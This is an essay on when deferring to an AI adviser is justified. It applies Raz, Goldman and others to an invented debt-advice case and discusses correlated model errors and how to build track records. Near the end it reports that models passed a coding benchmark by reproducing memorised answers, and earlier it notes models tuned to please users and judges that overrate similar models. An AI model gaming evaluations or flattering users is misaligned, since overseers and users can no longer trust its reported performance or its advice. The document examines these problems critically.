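# Knowing when an AI system is the better judge of one's reasons

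## What must be true before deferring to an AI is justified?

Deference is acting or believing as a source says because the source says so. A patient who takes a tablet on her doctor's word is deferring, and so is a driver who takes a turning only because it is the route on his navigation app. Philosophers have mostly studied deference to governments, courts and human experts, but the question of when deference is justified now also arises for AI systems, which people consult about illness, law and money. Here, "system" means the model together with its instructions, its tools and the software around it.

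Much of the discussion goes back to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who thought of authority as a service. On his account, people are normally justified in deferring to someone when following that person's judgment helps them act on their own reasons better than relying on their own judgment would. Whether this condition holds in a given case is largely a question of fact, which someone has to establish. But people who cannot answer a question well usually cannot judge someone else's answer to it either, so those who would gain most from deferring are often the least able to check whether the condition holds.

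### Ana and the charity

In an invented example, Ana owes 19,000 on credit cards and a bank loan, and another 2,000 to her sister. She can enter a repayment plan and pay a fixed sum every month for six years, or she can go through insolvency. Insolvency would clear most of the debt much sooner, but she might lose the car she drives to work, and her sister would be treated like any other creditor.

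A local debt-advice charity has two human advisers and a six-week waiting list. It is considering an AI adviser that would make recommendations based on the debts, income and circumstances a client types in. Ana, a client, would have to decide whether to act on its recommendation, and the charity has to decide whether its clients should rely on the system at all.

### Raz's three conditions

Raz held that an authority should base its directives mainly on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. By reasons he means facts that count for or against doing something. For example, Ana's wage leaves her 240 a month after rent and food, she cannot keep her job without a car, and her sister lent the money on a promise. These facts would apply to Ana even if nobody had ever built the AI adviser.

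The test, called the normal justification condition, dates from Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Raz wrote that the normal way to establish one person's authority over another is to show that the other "is likely better to comply with reasons which apply to him" by treating the directives as binding and trying to follow them than "by trying to follow the reasons which apply to him directly". In a parenthesis, Raz excludes the directives themselves from these reasons. Otherwise, a source could pass the test by creating the reasons that it then helped people to satisfy.

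Twenty years later Raz (2006), in *The Problem of Authority*, paired this with an independence condition, which requires that on the matter in question "it is better to conform to reason than to decide for oneself". This condition is often easy to satisfy. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member who does not care about water toys loses nothing by leaving the matter to the board. Other decisions matter to people partly because they make them themselves. Cyr's *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, a set of slides that applies Raz's test to algorithmic decision tools, adds that people, rather than the nature of the issue, determine which decisions are of this kind. Ana probably does not mind if software works out which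 procedures she qualifies for. She may well mind if it decides whether her sister gets her money back, and prefer to decide that herself even at some risk of deciding worse.

Raz's remaining requirement is the knowability condition: the people who defer must be able to form reliable beliefs that the other two conditions hold.

Raz built this account mainly for law, and it may not carry over to an AI adviser, which has no right to Ana's obedience. McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, reconstructs an exchange about a case very close to hers. The philosopher Stephen Darwall imagined that he would provide better for his retirement if he simply followed a financial expert's directives. The normal justification condition seems to hold, yet the expert has no standing to give him orders. Raz agreed that she has no such standing, but replied that she has epistemic authority,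 because her expertise makes her opinion a reason for Darwall to believe that a certain fund is the one to choose. Raz added that once Darwall believes this, he knows what to do as well as she does, so the condition no longer holds.

Read strictly, the condition would strangely be cancelled each time good advice succeeded. McBride notes that on this reading even an uncontroversial financial expert would not, without some addition, count as an epistemic authority. Ana seems able to avoid this problem by making the comparison before she has the recommendation, while the AI may still be the better judge, and using it to decide whether to believe the recommendation.

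In the same exchange, Raz took the expert's instruction to be conditional: if you are going to invest in a pension fund, choose this one. McBride observes that the expert would need a very broad range of knowledge to drop the "if". This point matters more for Ana, because an adviser needs to know about creditors and budgets to tell her "If you choose the repayment plan, offer 240 a month", but would need to know about Ana herself to tell her to choose insolvency.

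### The two results to compare

Raz wrote no formula, but his condition compares two expected results, and one can write it as an inequality:

$$E[\,C \mid \text{Ana follows the AI};\ q,\ t\,] \;>\; E[\,C \mid \text{Ana decides unaided};\ q,\ t\,]$$

Here $C$ is how well Ana's eventual action complies with the reasons that apply to her, on a scale from 0 to 1. The letter $q$ stands for the kind of question, $t$ for the period, and $E$ for the average over possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

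Both sides of the comparison are about Ana. The left-hand side is her result when she uses the system, including the effects of anything she forgets to type in or misreads in the reply, so it may be much lower than the system's score in a test with complete files. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), a paper on trust in chatbots, describes a theory of epistemic authority with the same comparative form, in which a source has authority if a rational person judges that it can reach a more accurate conclusion than she could on her own. Raz's condition is a little more demanding because it concerns what she does as well as what she concludes.

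The inequality depends on the person as well as the AI, so it can hold for one client and not for another. Quigley (2023), in *Against Deference to Authority*, calls authority of this sort "piecemeal" and repeats Raz's example of a pharmacologist who has good reason to defer to the law on many subjects, but who complies better with her reasons by thinking for herself about which drugs are safe to take. Similarly, a retired insolvency lawyer who comes to the charity with debts of his own may do better by relying on his own judgment than by deferring to an AI that would be a great help to Ana.

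It also follows that high accuracy is not enough to justify deferring, because an adviser that errs less often may make worse errors. Suppose the AI adviser picks the better option for 90 clients in 100, and people like Ana, deciding on their own, pick it 80 times in 100. A right choice scores 1. When Ana chooses wrongly, she stays too long in a repayment plan that she can still leave, which scores 0.6. When the AI errs, it sends people into an insolvency they did not need, which scores 0. Following the AI then scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90 on average, and deciding alone scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92, so Ana does better to decide alone even though the AI is more accurate.

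An average can also mislead by hiding how accurate the system is on a particular kind of case. Suppose the charity tests the system on 600 past cases and it gets 540 right, again 90 per cent. It got 485 right among the 500 clients with a steady salary, but only 55 among the 100 whose incomes changed from week to week. Ana works shifts, so the relevant figure for her is 55 per cent, and she might do better alone. Conversely, a system that is right only 60 per cent of the time satisfies the inequality for someone who would be right 40 per cent of the time, provided the mistakes are about equally harmful.

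People's unaided results can also change. Cyr lists loss of skill among the possible effects of automation. If clients stop opening their bank letters because the AI reads them, their unaided results get worse and the gap in the AI's favour grows, even though the AI has not improved. A widening gap is therefore weak evidence that the system is getting better.

Raz compares the source only with the person unaided, but Ana has other options. Suppose she would score 0.70 alone, 0.90 with the AI and 0.95 with one of the charity's human advisers. The AI meets the normal justification condition, but she should still see the adviser. If a creditor is taking her to court in a fortnight and the six-week wait would lower the adviser's 0.95 to 0.85, she should use the AI. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* includes this wider comparison by defining a source's expertise on an issue relative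 to the other ways knowledge might reach someone. Evidence that clients do better with the AI than with no help would support offering it to people on the charity's waiting list, but not dismissing the two advisers.

### An advantage Ana cannot detect

Suppose the inequality is true and Ana has no way to tell. Its truth may not be enough to justify deferring to the AI, even though she would do better if she followed it.

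Raz disagreed. In a passage Placani quotes, he calls a belief in someone's authority "haphazard" when the believer cannot have trustworthy grounds for thinking that the conditions hold. Suppose Ana scores 0.70 on her own and has three AI advisers on her phone, all fluent and confident. She would score 0.90 with one of them and 0.50 with each of the others. If she cannot tell them apart and picks at random, her expected score is (0.90 + 0.50 + 0.50) / 3, or about 0.63, which is lower than her score alone. She may pick the better judge by luck, but she is just as likely to pick either of the others.

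Raz requires only that Ana *can* know, even if she has not yet found out. McBride states this as a condition on the subject, who must be able to know that the other party knows better. Raz also holds that the more important the potential improvement is, the more inquiry is reasonable. Six years of repayments therefore justify more checking than the choice of a restaurant. These conditions don't require Ana to do the testing herself, but the charity's word helps her only if she has grounds to trust the charity.

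The limits of the advantage must also be knowable. Quigley argues that they often are not, because of what he calls accidental expertise: a person with no general competence may happen to know a fact that bears on her own case. Ana knows that her sister is about to lose her job, and the AI adviser's form has no box for that. Nobody can list in advance all such facts that clients might know, so nobody can say exactly when the system is the better judge. Quigley is writing about laws, which are necessarily general and bind people who cannot add to them. His objection is weaker against an adviser that takes questions, because Ana can type in the missing fact. It still applies when she does not realise that the fact matters.

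### Placani's doubts about knowability

Placani doubts that people can satisfy the knowability condition even in principle, on three grounds.

Placani begins from Raz's distinction between believing a proposition and accepting it. To accept a proposition is to act on the assumption that it is true, because one believes there is sufficient reason to act that way. Either is possible without the other. Placani cites the philosopher Michael Bratman's case of someone who believes that a very tall ladder is stable but, because so much depends on it, does not accept that it is until she has checked. The normal justification condition establishes that a person does better by *treating* a source as an authority. Placani argues that this is a reason to accept the source as legitimate but does not support the belief that it is, which knowability requires.

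Raz's wording contains a fairly good answer, because he wrote that subjects must be able to know "the fact that the two conditions are met". Whether Ana would do better by following the AI is an ordinary factual question, and evidence can count for or against it. A source that meets both conditions might still lack legitimacy, since Raz allowed that they are not always sufficient. This matters a great deal for a government that claims a right to obedience, but very little for Ana, who only wants to know whether to rely on the advice. Placani is still right that a false belief can explain an action, and sometimes excuse it, without justifying it, a point she draws from the philosopher Ulrike Heuer. If Ana has careful grounds for thinking the AI is the better judge and it is in fact worse, nobody should blame her, but the condition was not met.

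Placani next argues that Ana cannot know whether the independence condition holds when the values it involves are incommensurable, meaning that no common measure ranks them. The condition requires her to weigh doing better against deciding for herself, and Raz conceded that the two may "often" be incomparable. It is then undetermined whether a person is subject to the authority, a result Raz called uncomfortable.

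Where the matter is undetermined, Ana isn't missing a fact that would settle it. She can know that neither side outweighs the other, and since she owes the AI no obedience, she may go either way. Raz also denied that the two concerns are always unrelated. Moreover, the deadlock seldom covers a whole decision. Ana can readily defer to the AI on the eligibility rules and keep for herself the question of her sister, where the deadlock is real. Advice that has to trade one value against another is a harder problem.

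The last ground is that "right reason", which authority is supposed to help people conform to, is vague. Raz never fully explained it, and people with different beliefs and traditions will understand it differently. Someone testing whether an authority brings her closer to right reason seems to need some idea of what it requires. Placani adds that a person who lets directives replace her own reasons may become unable to notice when the directives are wrong.

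Ana needs only to rank two ways of choosing, which doesn't require the complete theory of right reason that grading every choice would. It is enough to recognise some results as worse on anybody's view, such as a repayment plan that she cannot afford and that collapses after nine months, leaving her insolvent with the fees already paid. Placani herself grants that in many cases people can be fairly confident that no conflict over right reason will arise. Even if directives replace Ana's own reasons, she or the charity can still review how the advice has turned out, because, as Quigley notes, Raz's view rules out acting on the displaced reasons but not thinking about them. This reply fails when people disagree about which result is worse. If one person thinks that early relief is worth a damaged credit record and another does not, they will score the same advice differently, and counting collapsed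 plans will not settle which score is right. The doubt about right reason therefore seems the hardest of the three to answer, though only for questions of that kind.

### The claims to establish

Ana can often settle the independence condition by asking herself which decisions she wants to make on her own. To settle the inequality, she needs evidence from outside herself. The inequality consists of five claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

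1. The AI does better than Ana. A score for the AI alone cannot establish this. Somebody also has to find out how people like her fare without help, and a charity that never followed up the clients it turned away will not know.
2. It does better on these questions. Ana has a shifting income and a family loan, and success with salaried clients who owe money only to banks may not extend to her.
3. It does better by her reasons. Cyr raises the question of what a system is trained to optimise. If a developer tuned the adviser to maximise the sum that creditors recover, it could be excellent at that and serve Ana badly.
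4. It does better as she will actually use it, which may be on her phone at midnight, with the sister's loan left out because she is ashamed of it.
5. It still does better now. The charity ran its trial in the spring, and since then the developer may have replaced the model, or the legislature may have changed the insolvency rules.

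## Can a person without expertise tell who is the expert?

Ana cannot establish these claims by checking the AI's recommendation herself, because if she could check it, she would hardly need it. Plato describes the same difficulty in the *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor. Philosophers now call this the novice/expert problem, which is how to judge who is an expert in a field one cannot judge oneself.

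The philosopher John Hardwig, writing in 1985 and 1991, thought that a layperson's trust in an expert is at least partly "blind". She lacks the expert's reasons and usually couldn't assess them if she heard them. He still held that she can gain knowledge by trusting the right expert. But on his view she seems to have no good reason for trusting that expert over another, so if she chooses well, she is lucky. Raz's knowability condition is meant to exclude this kind of luck.

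Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replied that a novice can have reasons of a different sort. Ana may lack an adviser's reasons for recommending insolvency and still have reasons to think that the adviser has good ones. Similarly, jurors did not see the crime, but they can find out whether a witness was there and how good his eyesight is.

Seger's doctoral dissertation, *Experts & AI systems, explanation & trust*, extends the problem to AI. Seger calls a layperson's relationship with an expert and a user's relationship with an AI both "epistemically imbalanced", because the source can reach conclusions that the person asking could not reach, reproduce or sometimes even understand. If a doctor explains how she chose the doses and timings of a cancer treatment, the patient probably can't tell whether the explanation supports those choices. A user who reads an AI's explanation is in much the same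 position. Seger therefore uses the human case as a model, and expects that solving it will take us at least part of the way to an answer for AI. The imbalance seems to be the same, but it is less clear whether the same evidence can make up for it, since an AI has no career or colleagues in the ordinary sense.

Ana doesn't need the AI to be an expert in the full sense. For Goldman, an expert knows far more truths about a subject than most people do and can work out answers to new questions. Raz's condition requires only that Ana do better with the AI than without it. In the handbook chapter *Experts*, Grundmann imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but has a world-famous mathematician as a friend. The friend answers all his questions immediately. Grundmann denies that Max is an expert, but Ana could still sensibly take Max's word on a theorem as long as the friend keeps answering.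 She could rely in the same way on an AI that merely looked up the insolvency rules correctly.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to choose between two experts who disagree. Each has a rough counterpart when the candidate expert is an AI.

| Source of evidence | For a human debt adviser | For an AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | How she defends her advice and answers a rival | The system's explanations, or a debate between two systems |
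| Agreement of other experts | Other advisers recommend the same | Other models recommend the same |
| Appraisal by "meta-experts", who assess experts | Qualifications and references | Test scores, certificates, or ratings by another AI |
| Interests and biases | Who pays her, and for what | Who built and funds the system, and what they trained it to do |
| Track record | How her advice to past clients turned out | Its answers to past cases, scored against what turned out to be right |

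Goldman thought a novice who could not follow the experts' arguments might still notice that one expert always has a rebuttal and the other never does, and take this as a sign of greater expertise. He also warned that quick, smooth replies can mislead, because a well-coached witness gives them too. Language models reply quickly and smoothly whether or not they are right, so their fluency is even weaker evidence of expertise.

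Interests are easier for Ana to investigate. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. If creditors pay the developer of the AI adviser for each repayment plan it sets up, Ana should trust its recommendation of a plan less, and she can see why without knowing insolvency law. Goldman notes that a bias common to a whole field is much harder for a novice to detect. If several developers all reward their models for pleasing users, the models may all tend to tell clients what they hope to hear, and comparing them would not reveal the bias.

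Goldman thought that an expert's track record might be a novice's best evidence. But to score an expert's past answers, Ana has to know which were right, and a novice by definition doesn't. Goldman's solution distinguishes esoteric questions, which a novice cannot answer from her current position, from exoteric questions, which she can. A question can move from one group to the other. In his example, ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone on the street there that day will be able to see. If someone keeps making such predictions and they keep turning out true, a novice can infer that the person has some special way of knowing, without learning what it is.

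Repairs can be checked in the same way, since someone who has no idea how to fix an air-conditioning system can see that it runs again after the engineer's visit. Goldman adds that such successes are rarely lucky guesses, because a doctor who picks a medicine that works has chosen from tens of thousands. Ana's choice has only two options, so a coin flip would get it right half the time, and one good recommendation would be very weak evidence of expertise.

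### When a second opinion adds nothing

Suppose Ana asks a second AI and it also recommends insolvency. Agreement like this is often a good reason to be more confident. Goldman used Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, to show when it is not.

Let $H$ be the claim that insolvency is the better option for Ana, $X$ the event that model A recommends it, and $Y$ the event that model B does. The symbol $\neg H$ means that $H$ is false. Hearing from A alone multiplies the odds on $H$ by

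$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)}$$

This fraction is large if A recommends insolvency much more often when it is the better option than when it is not. Hearing the same from both models multiplies the odds by

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

B contributes only through the second fraction, which compares how often B agrees with A when A is right and when A is wrong. If these rates are equal, the fraction is 1 and B's agreement adds nothing. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. They are as reliable as he is, but even a thousand of them add nothing to his word. The same can happen when B doesn't always agree with A. If B agrees with A in 40 per cent of cases whether A is right or wrong, the fraction is still 1. Goldman calls such a source a "non-discriminating reflector".

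Suppose each model is right 80 per cent of the time, whichever option is better, and Ana starts from even odds. A's recommendation moves her to odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80 per cent. How much B's agreement adds depends on how B is related to A.

| Model B | Agrees when A is right | Agrees when A is wrong | Odds on H | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of A | 80% | 20% | 4 × 4 = 16 to 1 | 94% |
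| Shares many of A's errors | 90% | 60% | 4 × 1.5 = 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Copy of A | 100% | 100% | 4 × 1 = 4 to 1 | 80% |

All three versions of B are right 80 per cent of the time. For the one that shares many of A's errors, the sum is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. Ana therefore could not tell from a list of accuracy scores which second opinion was worth having. Someone would have to compare the two models' answers question by question.

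Disagreement can be more informative than agreement. With the version of B that shares many errors, the models disagree in 16 per cent of cases, and A is right in half of those. Agreement would raise Ana's confidence in A from 80 per cent to 86. Disagreement would lower it to 50, which is a good reason to join the queue for a human adviser and a warning she would never get from a copy of A.

The calculation also depends on the 80 per cent figure, which cannot be derived from agreement. Two independent models that are each right half the time agree quite often, but their agreement is no evidence that they are right. Grundmann makes the related objection that only agreement among experts counts, so a layperson who uses agreement as a test must already know who the experts are.

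The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman, roughly, that a novice like Ana could presume two advisers are independent until she learns otherwise. Goldman rejected this because people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third parties. He was willing to presume *partial* independence among scientists, since a novice can expect them to criticise one another. The standard is whether the second expert would have noticed if the first had been wrong. She might, if she ran her own experiment or tried to refute the first expert's reasons. An adviser at the charity who reads Ana's papers meets this standard, but one who types her details into the same AI and passes on the answer doesn't.

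### How often language models make the same mistakes

Developers train language models on much of the same text, which gives us some reason to expect the models to make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two large sets of multiple-choice answers. In one set, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In the other, with 349 models, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent for random choice.

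Ana cannot use these figures directly in the calculation, because they leave out cases where A is wrong and B is right. If B also errs on half of the questions that A gets wrong, and picks the same wrong option as A on 60 per cent of that half, it repeats only 30 per cent of A's errors.

Kim and colleagues also found that models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Some of the overlap among accurate models may be harmless, since they will agree on a "wrong" answer if the answer key is mistaken. But a user cannot safely assume that models from different companies err independently. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two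 models.

A test closer to Ana's situation gives a higher figure. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, and the best single model on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but a user without the answers could not tell which one. She also could not tell which model was best overall, so the vote might still have been a reasonable choice for her.

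Researchers have also estimated how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. For $k$ models whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, a common formula is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) studied nine models serving as judges and found an average correlation of 0.391 between them, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)). All nine were wrong together on 5.1 per cent of the items, which would almost never happen with independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind would barely help, since at this correlation a panel of any size is equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent judges (1 / 0.391). In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a panel of ten was equivalent to about 3.5.

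Choosing dissimilar models helps somewhat. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) combined three small models from different families and found that the mixture made their errors more varied and their agreement more informative. But its method needed a few thousand questions with known answers to learn when to trust the majority, and a novice has no such set. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed (the random starting point of training) did not eliminate shared errors. Two judges that differed only in their seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

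It is also hard to tell from the outside which models fail independently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. They corrected for wrong options that almost every model tends to choose, then scored each pair's remaining tendency to fail together on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Pairs whose answers to open-ended questions were most alike in meaning scored 0.141, and the least alike scored 0.139. Patterns shared between two models' texts, as detected by a file-compression program, were a better predictor. Pairs with many shared patterns scored 0.167, and pairs with few scored 0.086. So if two chatbots usually tell Ana different things, she learns little about whether they fail independently.

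The correction makes these scores look much smaller than the 87 per cent for Colombian law. It suits a study of whether models resemble each other, but it may not suit Ana. If a question about jointly owned cars misleads every model, a second model will repeat the first one's mistake, and it doesn't matter to her whether the cause is similar training or a tricky question.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on 568 forecasting questions. This very high figure deserves less weight because of how error is defined, as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Subtracting the same outcome from each model's forecast creates correlation by itself. Two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief.

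Overall, the evidence suggests that agreement between models is some reason to trust an answer, but a much weaker one than the number of models implies. None of these studies tested debt advice, so the figures for Ana's question could be better or worse.

### Does it take an expert to use the criteria?

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that Goldman's five sources are signs of real expertise and that people already use them. But he argues that using them well enough to settle whom to trust takes expertise. People who deny that humans are warming the climate can also produce fluent arguments, credentialed supporters and accusations of bias. When someone points to the scientific consensus, they reply that it is groupthink. To answer them, a layperson would have to know how much scientists in that field ought to rely on one another. Some reliance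 is healthy. Biologists, for example, accept the theory of evolution partly on trust, and this doesn't make them worse biologists.

Levy compares the novice to an expert who judges questions outside her own field, a practice philosophers call epistemic trespassing. If her verdicts there are unreliable, a novice's are unlikely to be better. Levy concludes that the criteria only extend trust that people already have. Someone who trusts a university will trust the people it gives degrees to, so someone who trusts the wrong institutions will end up trusting the wrong people, even if they apply the criteria just as carefully.

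Novices themselves are a further difficulty. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023) point out in *Non experts* that Goldman assumed novices were competent and unbiased. They draw on a review of the evidence by the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, which suggests that people consider a source's past performance and majority opinion, but also accept a message more readily when it fits what they already believe. Ana, for example, wants to repay her sister, so an AI that tells her she can will probably seem more competent to her than one that tells her she can't.

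Levy seems to be right about arguments. Grundmann independently reaches the same conclusion, arguing that a quack may do as well as an expert in a debate, and that a layperson would already need to be an expert to tell good objections from merely fluent ones.

If Ana relies on meta-experts to appraise the experts, she must decide which meta-experts to trust. Using another AI as the appraiser brings back the problem of shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that when one model grades the answers of others, it overrates less accurate models, especially those from the same company, because it accepts the wrong answers it would have given. It also underrates models that are more accurate than itself, which are the ones Ana would most like to find. Grundmann falls back on science as an institution that selects competent people through training, open competition and criticism. An AI adviser has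 not gone through that selection, so an institution would have to test it directly.

An adviser's interests are still a useful test, but a limited one. Levy notes that the tobacco industry funded a great deal of research, some of it on real but very rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking, and that it takes expertise to see how this money had a corrupting effect that public research money did not. Ana can find out that creditors fund an AI adviser, but not how far this has affected its recommendations. She can use what she learns about interests to rule an adviser out, but not to show that one is an expert, because, as Grundmann says, people who know nothing can be honest and impartial too.

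Agreement between AI systems is better evidence of expertise than Levy's argument would suggest. Levy objected that only an insider can tell whether experts depend on one another too much. But the charity can test two AI systems for this from the outside, by giving both its 600 past cases and counting how often they make the same errors. It doesn't need to know how the systems were built, but it does need to know the right answers to those cases, so agreement is useful only to someone who already has such a record.

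Levy concedes that track records help where outcomes are clear, but he doubts that they matter much in practice: "were the criterion useful, we'd already have used it by now". That is plausible for decades-long public disputes in which one side works hard to obscure the record, but much less so for an AI adviser released last spring, whose record may be missing only because nobody has compiled it.

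Levy would add that Ana has to take the charity's word for its count, so the record only extends trust she already has. That is true, but the charity can check the count in its own files. Goldman also allowed that a novice can verify a few experts by their results and then rely on them to vouch for others. Ana may have her own grounds for trusting the charity, if it told her neighbour that the bailiffs would stop calling and they did.

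She can also check a few of the AI's statements herself, such as which documents the court will ask for, or whether her bank will accept 240 a month. Levy's example of a car mechanic shows the limits of such checks. If new brake pads work well, the customer has evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but hardly any that the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, if the court accepts Ana's forms at the first attempt, she learns that the AI can get the forms right, but not whether she should have gone through insolvency at all.

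## What does a good track record prove, and how many cases does it take?

Some questions in debt advice have a clear answer within weeks. If Ana applies to a debt scheme, an official accepts or refuses her, and the charity then knows whether the AI was right that she qualified. The charity can build a track record for the AI on questions like this. Advice about whether Ana should choose insolvency is much harder to score, because the results come late and nobody sees how the other option would have gone.

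Since Raz's condition is a comparison, the charity has to put the same questions to the AI and to whoever would otherwise answer them.

### Counting the disagreements

Suppose the charity picks 200 clients who are waiting for an official's decision. It asks the AI and one of its human advisers, separately, whether each client qualifies. When the decisions arrive, the AI turns out to be right about 150 clients and the adviser about 130.

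| | Adviser right | Adviser wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 110 | 40 | 150 |
| AI wrong | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

On 140 of the questions both were right or both were wrong, so those questions cannot show which of them is better. The evidence lies in the other 60, which split 40 to 20 in the AI's favour. Statisticians call this a paired comparison. If the AI and the adviser were equally good, each of the 60 would be like the toss of a fair coin, and the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be

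$$p = 2\sum_{k=40}^{60}\binom{60}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{60} \approx 0.01$$

Chance would rarely produce such a result, so the charity has fairly good evidence that the AI is better at these questions. It is less clear how much better, because the AI leads by 10 percentage points with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2.5 to 17.5 points.

If the charity had stopped at 50 questions and found the same rates, the two would have differed on 15 questions, split 10 to 5 in the AI's favour. Chance alone produces a split at least that uneven about 30 per cent of the time. The interval would run from the AI being 5 points worse to 25 points better. A developer could advertise the same percentages after either trial, so Ana should ask for the number of cases as well as the score.

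If the AI's true advantage is the one in the table, the charity needs about 230 questions for a four-in-five chance of a result with p below 0.05. If the advantage is half as large, it needs more than 900. These estimates assume that the questions are independent. If 25 of the 40 errors that only the adviser made came from misreading one rule about jointly owned cars, the charity has mostly learned that she misread that rule, which she could correct in an afternoon.

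The adviser is the right comparison for a charity deciding how to use its staff. But Ana may have no adviser for six weeks, so in her case the AI should be compared with the client's own judgment. To do this, the charity could ask each client whether she thinks she qualifies, before she hears anyone else's answer, and compare the AI's answers with the clients' answers.

### Grave errors that are too rare to count

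The AI might also make a rare but very harmful mistake, such as telling a client who is about to lose her home that she can ignore a court letter. The charity might want to be confident that this happens in fewer than 1 case in 1,000, but a trial of 200 questions is far too small to show that.

If the true rate of such errors is $r$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ cases is $(1-r)^n$. The highest rate that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of a clean run is roughly

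$$r \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no grave errors in its 600 past cases, the charity can rule out a rate above about 1 in 200. A system that makes a grave error once in 1,000 cases would still have a 55 per cent chance of making none in 600. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, the charity needs about 3,000 cases without a grave error, or about 4,700 in all if one occurs. At 400 clients a year, 3,000 cases would take seven and a half years, and the developer would probably have replaced the system long before then.

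Several charities could pool their cases. They could also write cases designed to provoke the mistake, which is a much quicker way to find out that a system can make it. But if nobody manages to provoke the mistake, they still don't know how often it happens with ordinary clients. The charity has probably never shown that its human advisers make the mistake in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases either.

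### Chosen cases

These calculations assume that nobody picked the cases by their results. A developer who publishes 50 successes may have run 500 trials. Picking the best of several systems has a similar effect. If the charity tests 20 AI advisers that are all exactly as good as its own staff, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will beat the staff with p below 0.05. The charity should test the winner again on new cases before believing the score.

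The choice of cases can also make a good source look bad. Huang notes in *Track Records* that a top scientist who is interested only in extremely difficult questions may have a worse record than less able colleagues. The charity's advisers may have the same problem if the simple cases go to the AI, which is another reason to compare the two on the same clients.

Huang's main result is more surprising because it arises even when everyone works on the same problem and can see each other's correctly scored records. In a computer simulation, scientists estimate the bias of a coin from their own tosses, and each has a public score for how well they have predicted the tosses so far. In one version they use only their own evidence, while in the other they also average in the opinions of the top scorers. The second group ends up with less accurate beliefs, and the scientists they defer to are less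 likely to be the accurate ones, because everyone settles too early on the opinions of a few.

Huang modelled a community of experts, but something similar could happen at a charity with a chatbot. If the AI does well in its first month and the advisers start checking its answer before giving their own, later comparisons will show close agreement but no longer measure the advisers' own judgment. To avoid this, the advisers should write down their answers before they see the AI's.

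### Answers seen in training, and faulty marking

An honest record seems easy to keep in software engineering, because a program can run the AI's code and mark it automatically. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 automatically marked problems from public software projects. Three experts checked each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024, and developers then used it widely to compare models.

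OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its older model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and in 59.4 per cent of them the tests or the problem description had serious faults. Some tests required a function to have a name that the description never mentioned, so correct solutions failed. That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16 per cent of the full set, so a system that had never seen the answers would struggle to score much above 84 per cent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent.

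Many models had been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI used one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. All three could reproduce details of some problem descriptions or the original human repairs. Google's model reproduced the description and the repair when given only a problem's reference number. Training on the answers and faulty marking also compounded each other, because a model that had memorized the original repair could supply the function name missing from the problem description and pass.

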